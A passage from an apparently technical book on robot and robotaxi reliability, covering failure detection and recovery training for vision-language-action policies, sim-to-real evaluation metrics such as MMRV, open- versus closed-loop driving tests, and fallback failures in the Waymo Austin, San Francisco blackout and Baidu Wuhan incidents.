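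The denominators of the recovery rates also look too small. Yu and Qiu define a recovery opportunity as a failure event, so every failed trial should contain at least one. ACT failed 53 times but had only 31 recorded opportunities. If we count each failed trial as one missed recovery, ACT's recovery rate falls to 2 in 55, or about 4%, and π0.5's to 8 in 43, or about 19%. Testers should therefore define a recoverable error before trials begin, for instance as any drop that leaves the object within the arm's reach.

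Even so, recovery made a large difference on the longest task. π0.5 packed all the snacks in 11 of 20 trials, and the study lists six of these successes as involving recovery from an error. If those are six separate trials, the model would have succeeded only five times without recovering. In the 20-step example, recovering from 5% of errors would raise success from 67% to 68%, while recovering from 31% would raise it to 76%.

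### Long household tasks

Household chores are much longer than the tasks above, and robots must often move between rooms to do them. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested policies on 50 such chores in simulation. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) won with a policy based on π0.5 and report a score of 26%. The score gives partial credit for the share of a chore's goals that the robot achieves, so 26% isn't the share of chores it finished.

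A partial score helps locate accumulated errors if testers also break down the results by goal. Suppose two robots each have to put away four cups and both score 50%. One puts away two cups in every run and then stops, while the other puts away all four in half its runs and none in the rest. The first may be drifting into unfamiliar states as the run goes on, and the second probably has trouble at the start. Testers should report the share of fully completed tasks, the partial score, and the step where each run stopped making progress.

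### Detecting that a run is going wrong

A robot can recover from an error only if something detects it. *SAFE* detects failures using features from the VLA's last layer, just before the network turns them into actions. One version of the detector scores each time step and adds up the scores, so the total keeps rising while the features look like those of failed runs. Another uses a small network with a memory. Both take less than a millisecond per step.

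The alarm threshold varies during a run. The researchers set it using the scores of successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs, such as 15%, should trigger a false alarm. In two simulated examples, the arm missed its grasp but went on to the placing movement, and the detector raised an alarm. State mismatches of this kind were very common on the SO-101.

The detector's accuracy on new tasks fell further on a physical Franka arm than in simulation. It gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 87% of the time on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. The researchers suspect the physical tasks were so varied that their failures shared no pattern in the features. Three of the five set-ups exceeded the limit on false alarms on new tasks, a problem Podolinsky and colleagues' detector also had.

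The detector can raise an early alarm without having found an error. In one simulated set-up, it predicted 40% of failures after the first time step, when the arm had hardly moved. It was presumably responding to a difficult scene or task. Such an alarm is useful for deciding whether to start, but it doesn't show which movement to correct.

Testers also need to make sure that a detector isn't just measuring how long a run lasts. In three of the set-ups, the simulator stops a successful run when the task is done but lets a failed run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would look perfect. The researchers therefore compared successful and failed runs of each task at the same length.

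### Training robots to recover

A robot that detects a failing run also needs to have learned how to correct it. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that creates examples of failures and corrections in simulation. The software takes a correct run and makes the task fail by shifting, turning or freezing the gripper at one stage. It then looks for a movement that brings the arm back towards the correct path, replays the run with that movement, and keeps the example only if the task now succeeds. This produced about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections for three tasks with cubes, plus 56,000 examples of normal progress.

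The researchers used these data to train a separate vision-language model. Every ten steps, it receives recent camera images and the instruction, decides whether the run is failing, and if so outputs a corrective arm movement. The VLA then resumes control.

In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) instead let a VLA produce its own failures. A motion planner corrected some of them, and the researchers added the corrected runs to the training data. This resembles DAgger, with a planner in place of the human expert. They also trained a second action generator on the uncorrected failures. When the robot chooses an action, the software steers it away from what the failure generator would do. The steering is weak when the two generators propose similar actions, such as reaching for a cup, and gets stronger as they diverge.

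A third method leaves the original VLA unchanged and adds a small module to it. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task and had a language model mark when each failure began. The module learns to do nothing before that moment and to shift the VLA's internal features towards those of similar successful runs after it. The language model's mark was within one action chunk of a person's in 80% of the 200 simulated failures, so marking failures this way could also help investigators who have many videos to sort.

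The table gives success rates without and with each method.

| Source | Policy and tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | OpenVLA, three simulated cube tasks | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT, same tasks | 90.7% | 98.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | π0-FAST, same tasks | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | π0.5, simulated: bowl on plate, spoon on bowl | 38.6% | 56.7% |
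| Zheng and colleagues | π0.5, simulated: can and banana on plate | 39.3% | 71.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | π0.5, physical arm: pick up a cube | 50% | 92% |
| Yu and colleagues | π0.5, four long simulated tasks | 49.5% | 60.5% |

The smallest gain, π0-FAST's, is weak evidence because it amounts to three runs, and each of Lin and colleagues' averages covers 75. The largest gain on a physical arm, from 50% to 92%, comes from 50 trials of one short task, so it provides little evidence about how errors accumulate over long tasks. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 16.7 percentage points on three physical tasks, including one with a soft object.

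Comparisons in two of the studies show that the gains came from data collected during deployment, including the failures. In the can-and-banana task, adding the corrected runs alone raised success from 39.3% to 56.0%, and steering away from failures accounted for the rest of the gain. When Yu and colleagues trained their module on successful demonstrations only, average success was 49.25%, no better than without the module.

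A high score for detecting failures can be misleading here too. The model from Lin and colleagues correctly distinguished failing runs from normal ones in 91% of test examples, compared with 70% for GPT-4o and 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But about 76% of the examples were failures, since a model that always answered "no failure" scored 24%. Always answering "failure" would have beaten both general-purpose models. On a robot that usually succeeds, the rate of false alarms matters more, because each one adds an unnecessary movement.

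All three methods have had only limited tests on new tasks. When spheres and a charger replaced the cubes, the correction model raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate from 53.3% to 70.7%, but the task was still to pick up and place single objects. The model can correct a badly aimed gripper but not the choice of the wrong object. Zheng and colleagues tried unfamiliar objects and cluttered tables, where a policy trained only on successes had a success rate of 11–16%. Adding corrected failures to the training data raised this to 41–55%, and steering raised it to 48–64%. Yu and colleagues tested their module on the same four simulated tasks they had collected failures from, and its gain fell only slightly, to 9.5 points, when they randomised the scenes.

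None of these tests shows whether a robot that has learned to recover a dropped cube can also recover from a jammed drawer. To find out, testers could leave one kind of error out of the recovery training, deliberately cause that error midway through a long task, and compare the recovery rate with the original policy's. They should also run the task without disturbance, because a correction model that interrupts good runs can introduce the small errors it was meant to remove.

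## Comparing simulation with the physical machine

Most of the recovery results above come from simulated arms, because a simulated arm can fail thousands of times without breaking anything. Whether the results hold for a physical arm depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on the physical machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes differences between the simulated and real worlds from differences in how well a policy performs in each. A robust policy may perform equally well in both despite large errors in the simulator, so engineers need to find out which errors affect the results before they correct any.

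### Where the gap comes from

Simulators simplify contact to run faster. They usually treat objects as rigid and compute contact at a few points, whereas a real fingertip flattens against a cup, and the cup can stick and slip within a single grasp. Simulated motors often deliver the commanded torque instantly, while real motors lag and their gears have play. A real battery also supplies less voltage under load, so the most forceful movements are weaker than in simulation.

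Simulated sensor noise is often random and independent from one reading to the next, but a real depth camera tends to lose data in the same places, such as the edges of objects. Rendered images may leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by camera motion. Simulated messages also arrive on time, while messages on a physical machine can have long and variable delays.

Simulated people either repeat a recording, whatever the machine does, or follow simple rules. nuPlan, a driving simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic, offers both. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested a replay of the human driver's recorded route with each kind. The replay scored 94 out of 100 among vehicles that repeated their recorded movements, but 80 among vehicles that followed a rule for keeping their distance. Changing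 only the simulated drivers therefore lowered the score by 14 points, partly because a replayed driver can't respond to changed traffic.

Which differences between simulation and the physical machine matter most depends on the machine. For walking, they are usually in the motors and the ground. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) found that standard physics described the rigid limbs of the four-legged robot ANYmal well, but not its motors, joint springs and control delays. For grasping, contact matters most, along with the camera images if a VLA controls the arm. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that engineers can often match a robot's geometry, joint limits and control rate, but that friction, deformation and play in the gears are harder to reproduce. For driving, images and other road users probably matter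 more than the car's own motion, which a simple model describes well until the tyres approach their limit of grip.

Training by trial and error reinforces whatever scores well in simulation, so a policy may also learn behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose an arm learns to lift a 300 g cup between two fingers, with a small penalty for squeezing. If the simulated coefficient of friction is 1.0, each finger has to press with about 1.5 N, and training pushes the policy towards that minimum. If the real coefficient is 0.6, each finger needs about 2.5 N, and the cup slips. Similarly, a robotaxi trained among simulated drivers who always brake may learn to pull out in front of them. Testers can look for such policies by slightly changing the simulator's friction, time step or driver behaviour. If the success rate drops sharply, the policy probably depends on a detail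 that the physical world won't reproduce.

### Running matched trials

To measure the gap, testers run the same policies on the same tasks in both places:

1. Replay one recorded sequence of commands in the simulator and on the machine, and compare the motions.
2. Build each task in both, with the same objects, starting positions, instructions, time limit and definition of success.
3. Run several policies from matched starts, with enough physical trials to tell the policies apart.
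4. Compare the success rates, the order of the policies and the kinds of failure.

The definition of success needs particular care. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated insertion that counts as a success because the part reaches the right depth, though it would not hold in a real fixture.

Suppose the trials give these success rates.

| Policy | Simulation | Reality | Difference in points |
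|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| B | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| C | 70% | 30% | 40 |

The simulator overestimates success by 28 points on average. It also ranks A above B, so a team that relied on it would deploy the wrong policy and lose five points of success. Subtracting 28 points from every simulated score would remove the average gap but leave A in front. A simulator that scored the policies at 95, 100 and 65% would be good enough for choosing a policy because it would rank them correctly, but its larger average gap, 35 points, would make it useless for estimating a failure rate.

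A team needs enough physical trials to detect a wrong ranking. With 20 trials each, 60% and 65% amount to 12 and 13 successes, so one lucky grasp could decide the order. The team needs about 1,500 trials of each policy to detect a true difference of that size four times out of five, but only about 40 of each to distinguish A from C.

A policy can have the same success rate in simulation and on the physical robot but fail in different ways. For example, it might fail 30% of the time in both, but by missing the cup in simulation and dropping it in reality. Engineers who work from the simulator would then improve its aim but not its grip.

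### Measuring agreement

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot-arm set-ups, for testing policies trained on data from physical robots. The paper uses two measures of agreement between simulated and real success rates.

The Pearson correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line. In the example it is 0.79. It doesn't measure the average gap between the rates, and it depends on which policies are included. Adding a very poor policy to a group of similar, good ones can raise *r* even if the simulated rates don't distinguish between the good ones.

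The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real difference in success among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these differences over all *N* policies:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|, counting only wrongly ordered pairs

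Here *R* is the real success rate, and a policy with no wrongly ordered pair contributes zero. In the example, A and B each contribute 0.05 and C contributes nothing, so MMRV is 0.033. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares only the policies' rankings in simulation and in reality, and is 0.5. If A's real success rate were 31% instead of 60%, ρ would still be 0.5, but MMRV would rise to 0.227, because choosing A instead of B would lower the real success rate by 34 percentage points.

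For one of the two set-ups, Li and colleagues compared six trained versions of policies on three groups of tasks. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and recoloured the objects and the arm to match. SIMPLER then reached an average *r* of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Averaging over scenes with randomly varied appearance instead gave 0.778 and 0.143. Measuring how far a policy's actions differ from recorded ones, a common shortcut, did worse, at 0.308 and 0.375. One of the six versions came from the start of its training, which widened the range of success rates and may have raised *r*.

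Matching only part of a simulated scene to the real one can give worse results than matching none of it. In drawer tasks, matching the background, drawer and robot cut the average difference in success rate from 27 to 14 points and lowered MMRV from 0.087 to 0.050. Matching the background and drawer but not the robot raised MMRV to 0.142.

Later tests of SIMPLER were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) introduced a system for running physical trials automatically, and found that these trials matched human-run trials more closely than SIMPLER did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators, using five VLAs, nine tabletop tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the objects and the wording of the instruction. The table shows averages over these changes.

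| Simulator | ρ | *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (no new objects) | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the VLAs on a little simulator data | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's *r* of 0.402 doesn't contradict the earlier 0.924, because the policies, tasks and changes were different. How well a simulator agrees with the physical machine depends on the policies and tasks being tested, so a team has to measure agreement again for its own policies and tasks.

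The order of the three simulators is also tentative, because each correlation rests on only five policies. For each kind of change, each policy had five physical trials per task, or about 45 over nine tasks, which leaves a margin of error of up to 15 points either way.

Comparing the failures is more informative than comparing the ranking. On the physical robot, new objects lowered success most and changes of appearance least, and REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, layout changes lowered success by far the most, so an engineer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong weakness. Fine-tuning helped because it made the VLAs more familiar with the simulator's images and physics, but according to the study, too much of it makes a model memorise fixed movements.

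Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate the next image from the robot's action. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested policies from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks and found that simulated scores correlated strongly with physical ones but were slightly higher. All the starting positions were within the range of situations in the simulator's training data, so the result doesn't cover unfamiliar situations.

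### Measuring the machine and varying the simulation

Each remedy addresses different sources of the gap, so *Physical AI* advises identifying the source first. If identical commands produce different motions, the fault is in the simulated motors or physics. If the motions match but the sensor data differ for the same state, the fault is in the simulated sensors or their timing.

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means measuring the machine's parameters and copying them into the simulator. For SIMPLER, Li and colleagues took recorded commands and arm movements from existing demonstrations and replayed the commands in simulation. They then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized the error in the gripper's position and angle. They repeated the search three times, narrowing the range each time.

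With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a drinks can that the physical arm had picked up. With the fitted settings, it grasped the can. The fitted settings gave a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV, where lower is better) of 0.031 on this task, compared with 0.070 and 0.100 for two less accurate sets of settings.

System identification can't correct for an effect that the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulator treats a sponge as a rigid body, no value of stiffness or friction will make it bend. Its measurements also go out of date as gears wear, motors heat up and batteries age.

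Engineers use domain randomisation because some of the values in a simulator will be wrong. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity, draw new values for every simulated run, and train one policy to cope with all of them. The physical machine should then look like one more variation. For *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), researchers trained a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in 4,096 simulations at once. They varied quantities such as foot friction and body mass by 5 to 20% and pushed the robot at random. They report that policies trained before they added a learned model of the motors had significant trouble with the sim-to-real gap.

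A likely reason is that varying friction and mass doesn't reproduce motor lag. Randomisation covers only the kinds of effect that are varied, and only within the chosen ranges. Wider ranges cover more cases, but *Contact-UAN* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, notes that they can make a policy overcautious or inefficient. For example, a robot trained to walk on both ice and rubber may shuffle on every floor. The paper also reports that recent humanoid systems have moved towards less randomisation and more accurate models.

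### Learned motor models and physical data

A learned motor model replaces the simulator's idealised motor with a neural network. For ANYmal, Hwangbo and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They measured the robot's physical parameters and estimated how uncertain each one was.
2. They recorded commands and the resulting joint torques on the physical robot, and trained a network to predict torque from commands.
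3. They used this network for all 12 joints in the simulator and trained a walking policy there by trial and error.
4. They transferred the policy to the robot without further training.

ANYmal walked for five minutes without a failure. In a running test, its average speed was 2.2% off the commanded speed, about twice the error in simulation. It also ran 25% faster than its previous record. The experiment is from 2019, but the method is still used, including in the Go1 work.

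A motor model does not represent slippery ground or soft objects. The original method also needs joints that can measure torque, which many robots lack. *Contact-UAN* instead learns a correction to the simulated motors from the robot's own motion data. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) notes that methods that learn from one machine's data require engineers to collect it again when the hardware changes.

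The remaining remedy is to keep training on data from the machine's own runs, including corrected failures, as Zheng and colleagues did in their cube-picking experiment.

Physical runs are slow and can damage the robot, so some researchers use them to correct a simulator rather than to train the policy directly. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a method for legged robots that adjusts a learned model of the robot's motion to fit recorded physical runs, then retrains the policy entirely inside that model.

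Neither approach covers conditions that the physical runs didn't include. If every recorded run took place on a dry floor, fine-tuning may improve walking on dry floors without helping on wet ones. The runs will also lack very rare or dangerous events, which engineers most need a simulator to study.

### Why a good driving plan can still lead off the road

Open-loop tests on recorded drives are cheap and repeatable, but they never put the software in a situation its own errors created. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Open-loop tests often mark down safe alternatives to the human driver's choice and leave out how other road users would react. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller, which may struggle to follow a path that scored well in an open-loop test.

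Dauner and colleagues demonstrated the problem in nuPlan, which can score a planner in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the other vehicles react in the closed-loop tests reported here.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: follow the lane and keep a distance | 38 | 77 |
| Same rule, with a tenth of the acceleration | 48 | 54 |
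| Small network given the lane's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| Rules that simulate 15 options and pick the best | 42 | 92 |
| Same rules, with a network adjusting the plan beyond two seconds | 84 | 92 |

The small network had the best open-loop score even though it received no information about other vehicles. In one scene it predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until the car left the road. In the same scene, the simple rule drove safely but chose a different lane from the human, which lowered its open-loop score.

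The clearest evidence is in the last two rows, where adjusting the planned path beyond the first two seconds doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. The score measures the path over eight seconds, but nuPlan's controller uses only the first two. The planners had perfect information about the road and the vehicles around them, so errors in perception can't explain the results.

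Newer open-loop tests measure whether a plan is safe rather than how closely it copies the human driver. NAVSIM takes one plan from a recorded moment, simulates it for four seconds and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems' published NAVSIM scores with their scores in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and found a rank correlation of 0.90.

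The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human's path and closed-loop scores across seven systems, but the figures in its table give −0.14. Neither value differs clearly from zero.

A correlation of 0.90 among eight systems still allows some to be ranked differently. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third overall, but it came fifth in Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly. Open-loop scores may be more reliable within one family of models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that open-loop results improved and closed-loop failures decreased, both predictably, as the researchers used more computing power to train the same design.

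NAVSIM's second version also tests recovery from small errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, generated images in advance from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was four seconds later. The system plans again from each position, and the positions nearest the end of its first plan count most toward the score. Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage score.

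Even so, high NAVSIM scores don't guarantee that a system can make a turn. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators built from recorded drives. Four of the models had scores from NAVSIM's second version, and 86–95% of their planned turns succeeded under a strict rule. When these four had to drive the turns in the simulators, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. Collisions with other vehicles ended only about a tenth of the failed turns, so traffic was not the main problem.

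To find the cause, Gao and colleagues changed the car's position or heading at the entrance to the junction, in turns that a model normally passed. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. Rotating it by 4° caused failures in 18–32% of turns, depending on the model, but only when the car pointed towards one particular side. In 71 failed turns, they then rotated each plan to correct the car's heading error. The car completed 36 of these turns without incident, compared with 3 when they rotated the plans in random directions. Small heading errors therefore seem to explain about half of these failures.

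Closed-loop training improved OpenPilot's lane-keeping model. The researchers retrained 5% of its parameters, first on recorded drives and then with DAgger in one of the simulators. Its pass rate rose from 19% to 76% in that simulator, and from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47% in the two simulators it hadn't trained in.

These comparisons are all between computer tests, and closed-loop simulators also give different results from one another. The model with the best pass rate in the HUGSIM simulator, 68%, passed only 9% of turns in another, AlpaSim. For five of the seven models, counting the retrained one, the developers had trained the model or reported results in one of the three simulators. These models passed an average of 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two. A developer should therefore test in at least one simulator not used in development, then repeat some of the turns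 with a physical car on a closed track. Starting the car a few degrees off its heading at the junction, both in the simulator and on the track, would show whether the simulator reproduces this failure as well as the pass rate.

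## When stopping or asking for help fails

When a driving model fails a turn in a simulator, the run ends, but on a public road the car is still in the junction, and its fallback, such as stopping or asking for help, determines what happens next.

### How a system decides that it cannot continue

Software can start a fallback for several reasons. A monitor may detect a fault, such as a late message or the mismatched wheel speeds that finally stopped the Cruise car. The vehicle may reach the edge of its ODD, for instance in fog. The planner may find no path that follows its rules, or perception may produce a result too uncertain to act on. Engineers set a threshold for each of these, balancing needless stops against missed failures.

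No threshold for stopping or asking for help will catch an error that looks like normal operation. The software on two Amazon drones registered a landing while they were still in the air, so it shut off the propellers and did not start a fallback.

Once a system has decided that it can't continue, it has four main choices.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Brakes and a rough idea of the lane | In fast traffic, on a railway crossing, or in the way of an ambulance |
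| Pull over | A view to the side, a position, and a map or image of the road edge | When someone is beside or under the vehicle, or the kerb is full |
| Retreat | A view behind and a clear way back | When people or vehicles have closed in behind, or a drone lacks the charge to return |
| Ask a person | A working link, a free assistant, and images that show the problem | When the vehicle can't safely wait, or the person can see less than its sensors detect |

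The right choice also depends on the machine. A drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over. A robot arm can usually freeze safely, but not if its gripper has closed on someone's hand.

Asking a person for help can work well. The Cruise car pulled over without waiting for anyone, but the NTSB says that after a Waymo robotaxi hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistance agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

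### Fallbacks that need the part that failed

A pullover relies on perception and localisation, so it is a poor response to losing either. Autoware's emergency stop needs less because it uses dead reckoning, but small errors still matter. For example, a car in the middle of its lane at 40 mph might lose track of its position while its heading estimate is off by 1°. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it travels 80 m and drifts 1.4 m to one side. A 2 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane has only 0.75 m to spare on each side, so it stops partly in the next lane. Braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in 32 m and limits the drift to about 0.6 m, but gives the driver behind less time to react.

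Remote assistance can fail because of the same problem that made the vehicle ask for help. The human assistant sees the road through the vehicle's cameras, so glare that hides a traffic light from the software may hide it from the person too. For each fallback, engineers should list the sensors, computers, maps and communication links it uses, then check which of them the original fault could also disable.

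### The wrong answer in Austin

Even when the car, link and camera all work, the person asked for help can give the wrong answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up students in Austin, Texas. It was in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with a 35 mph limit, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop.

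NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo robotaxi that drove past a school bus after asking for remote help. The robotaxi was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The robotaxi asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound lane beside the robotaxi. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

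The robotaxi had stopped correctly, and it would presumably have stayed there if the agent had replied "Yes". If so, the "No" passes the replay test for a first causal error. As in the Cruise case, other corrections might also have worked. The software could have kept the car stopped based on its own sensor data, or sent the question to a second agent.

A small calculation shows when one person's answer should be enough. Suppose the software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer 2% of such questions wrongly, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

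0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

A 16% probability is far too high to drive past children. If the software had started at 50%, the same "No" would have lowered the probability to 2%. A second, independent "No" would lower the 16% to about 0.4%, but answers from two agents looking at the same poor image are not independent.

The NTSB has not published the robotaxi's estimate, the images the agent received or the time the agent took to answer, and it has not determined a probable cause. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier. To investigate such an event, a company needs to log the prompt, the images the agent saw, the agent's answer, and the software's estimate before and after that answer. If the log contains only "No" and a command to proceed, an analyst may blame the agent and miss that the software gave one answer too much weight.

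### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance can also give the right answer too late. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that they should go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

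In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that a car that asks for confirmation waits until an agent answers. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and some cars stayed at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up efforts to park its cars or recall them to the depot.

The city's account comes from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the police, fire and emergency departments.

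| | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | About 5 p.m. | A Waymo was in the way of fire crews at the substation at about 2:20 p.m. |
| Scale | 829 cars in the area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, noon to 11 p.m. | 42 incidents at known locations, 2 p.m. to midnight; six on the previous Saturday |
| After rides stopped | Cars parked or returned to the depot | Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. |
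| Cars that first responders moved | Two that Waymo knew of | At least four |
| Emergency services | Declined to speculate | An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late; cars obstructed fire crews at two scenes |

The accounts don't necessarily conflict about when the problem started, because Waymo's time refers to dark signals and the car at the substation may have stopped for another reason. Neither count measures how often robotaxis failed to handle a dark signal. Waymo's total includes stops in ordinary congestion, and the city's omits events that staff were too busy to record. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, and the 829 cars averaged about two each.

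More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That may understate the software's part, since the cars were designed to wait for an answer however long it took.

City dispatchers also had to wait. Their 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders took two hours and 36 minutes in total, an average of about five minutes per call. One call lasted 53 minutes.

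### What happens when requests double

Suppose ten assistants each handle one request a minute on average, and the cars normally send six requests a minute. The table shows how long a car waits for an assistant. The first two rows use the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and handling times.

| Requests per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 seconds |
| 9 | 40 seconds |
| 12 | Keeps rising: about 2 minutes after ten minutes, 6 minutes after half an hour |

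At nine requests a minute, the team still keeps up, but a car waits nearly 30 times as long as usual. At twelve a minute, the queue grows by two cars every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and if requests then fall back to six a minute, the team needs another 15 minutes to clear the backlog. A backlog like this could be one reason reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended rides.

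The example may be too optimistic, because a waiting car can block others, which then ask for help too. Stanford CIS points out that robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. An assistant who treats each car as a separate problem might tell the second car in a line to go before the first has moved.

Outsiders can't do this calculation with Waymo's real figures. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a March 2026 city hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, but doesn't specify whether that is the whole staff or one shift. According to SFCTA, the company declined at the hearing to give its ratio of remote operators to cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need rules for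 how operators use remote assistance.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager explained at the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to send a request at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, cutting the requests from twelve to six would bring the wait back to 1.5 seconds. However, cars now cross some intersections without checking with a person who might have caught a mistake. Neither change limits how long a car waits when it sends a request about something else.

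### When the whole fleet fails together

Cars that run the same software, use the same map or depend on the same network can all fail at once, and a failure rate per car doesn't show this. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about one stops each day, and the chance of ten or more stopping on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If every stop comes from a fault that all the cars share, the whole fleet stops on about one day in 1,000 and no cars stop on the other days. The rate per car is the same in both cases, but a recovery crew that can collect one car a day could do little about 1,000 at once.

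Something similar happened to Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At 8:57 p.m., police began to receive reports of cars blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, and police blamed a "system failure", as The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at about 400 cars, which would mean that a quarter or more of them stopped, but published fleet sizes vary.

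The most specific explanation, which is unofficial, comes from 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese review written 100 days later. It attributes the event to lost communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Some were on ring roads and elevated highways, and other vehicles ran into them from behind. Police reported no injuries.

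One passenger's car stopped in the middle of an elevated road with trucks passing on both sides, and the emergency button didn't connect him to anyone. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, the car drove itself to the shoulder after nearly two hours. If that account is right, the car may have been able to reach the shoulder much earlier without help from the cloud. Baidu had still not published the cause or the details of its repair by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported the service's partial return to Wuhan's outer districts.

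The Wuhan cars apparently stopped because they lost their connection, whereas the San Francisco cars were connected but had too few remote staff to help them. Stopping in place was a reasonable response for a single car, but in both cities it caused problems because many cars did it at once.

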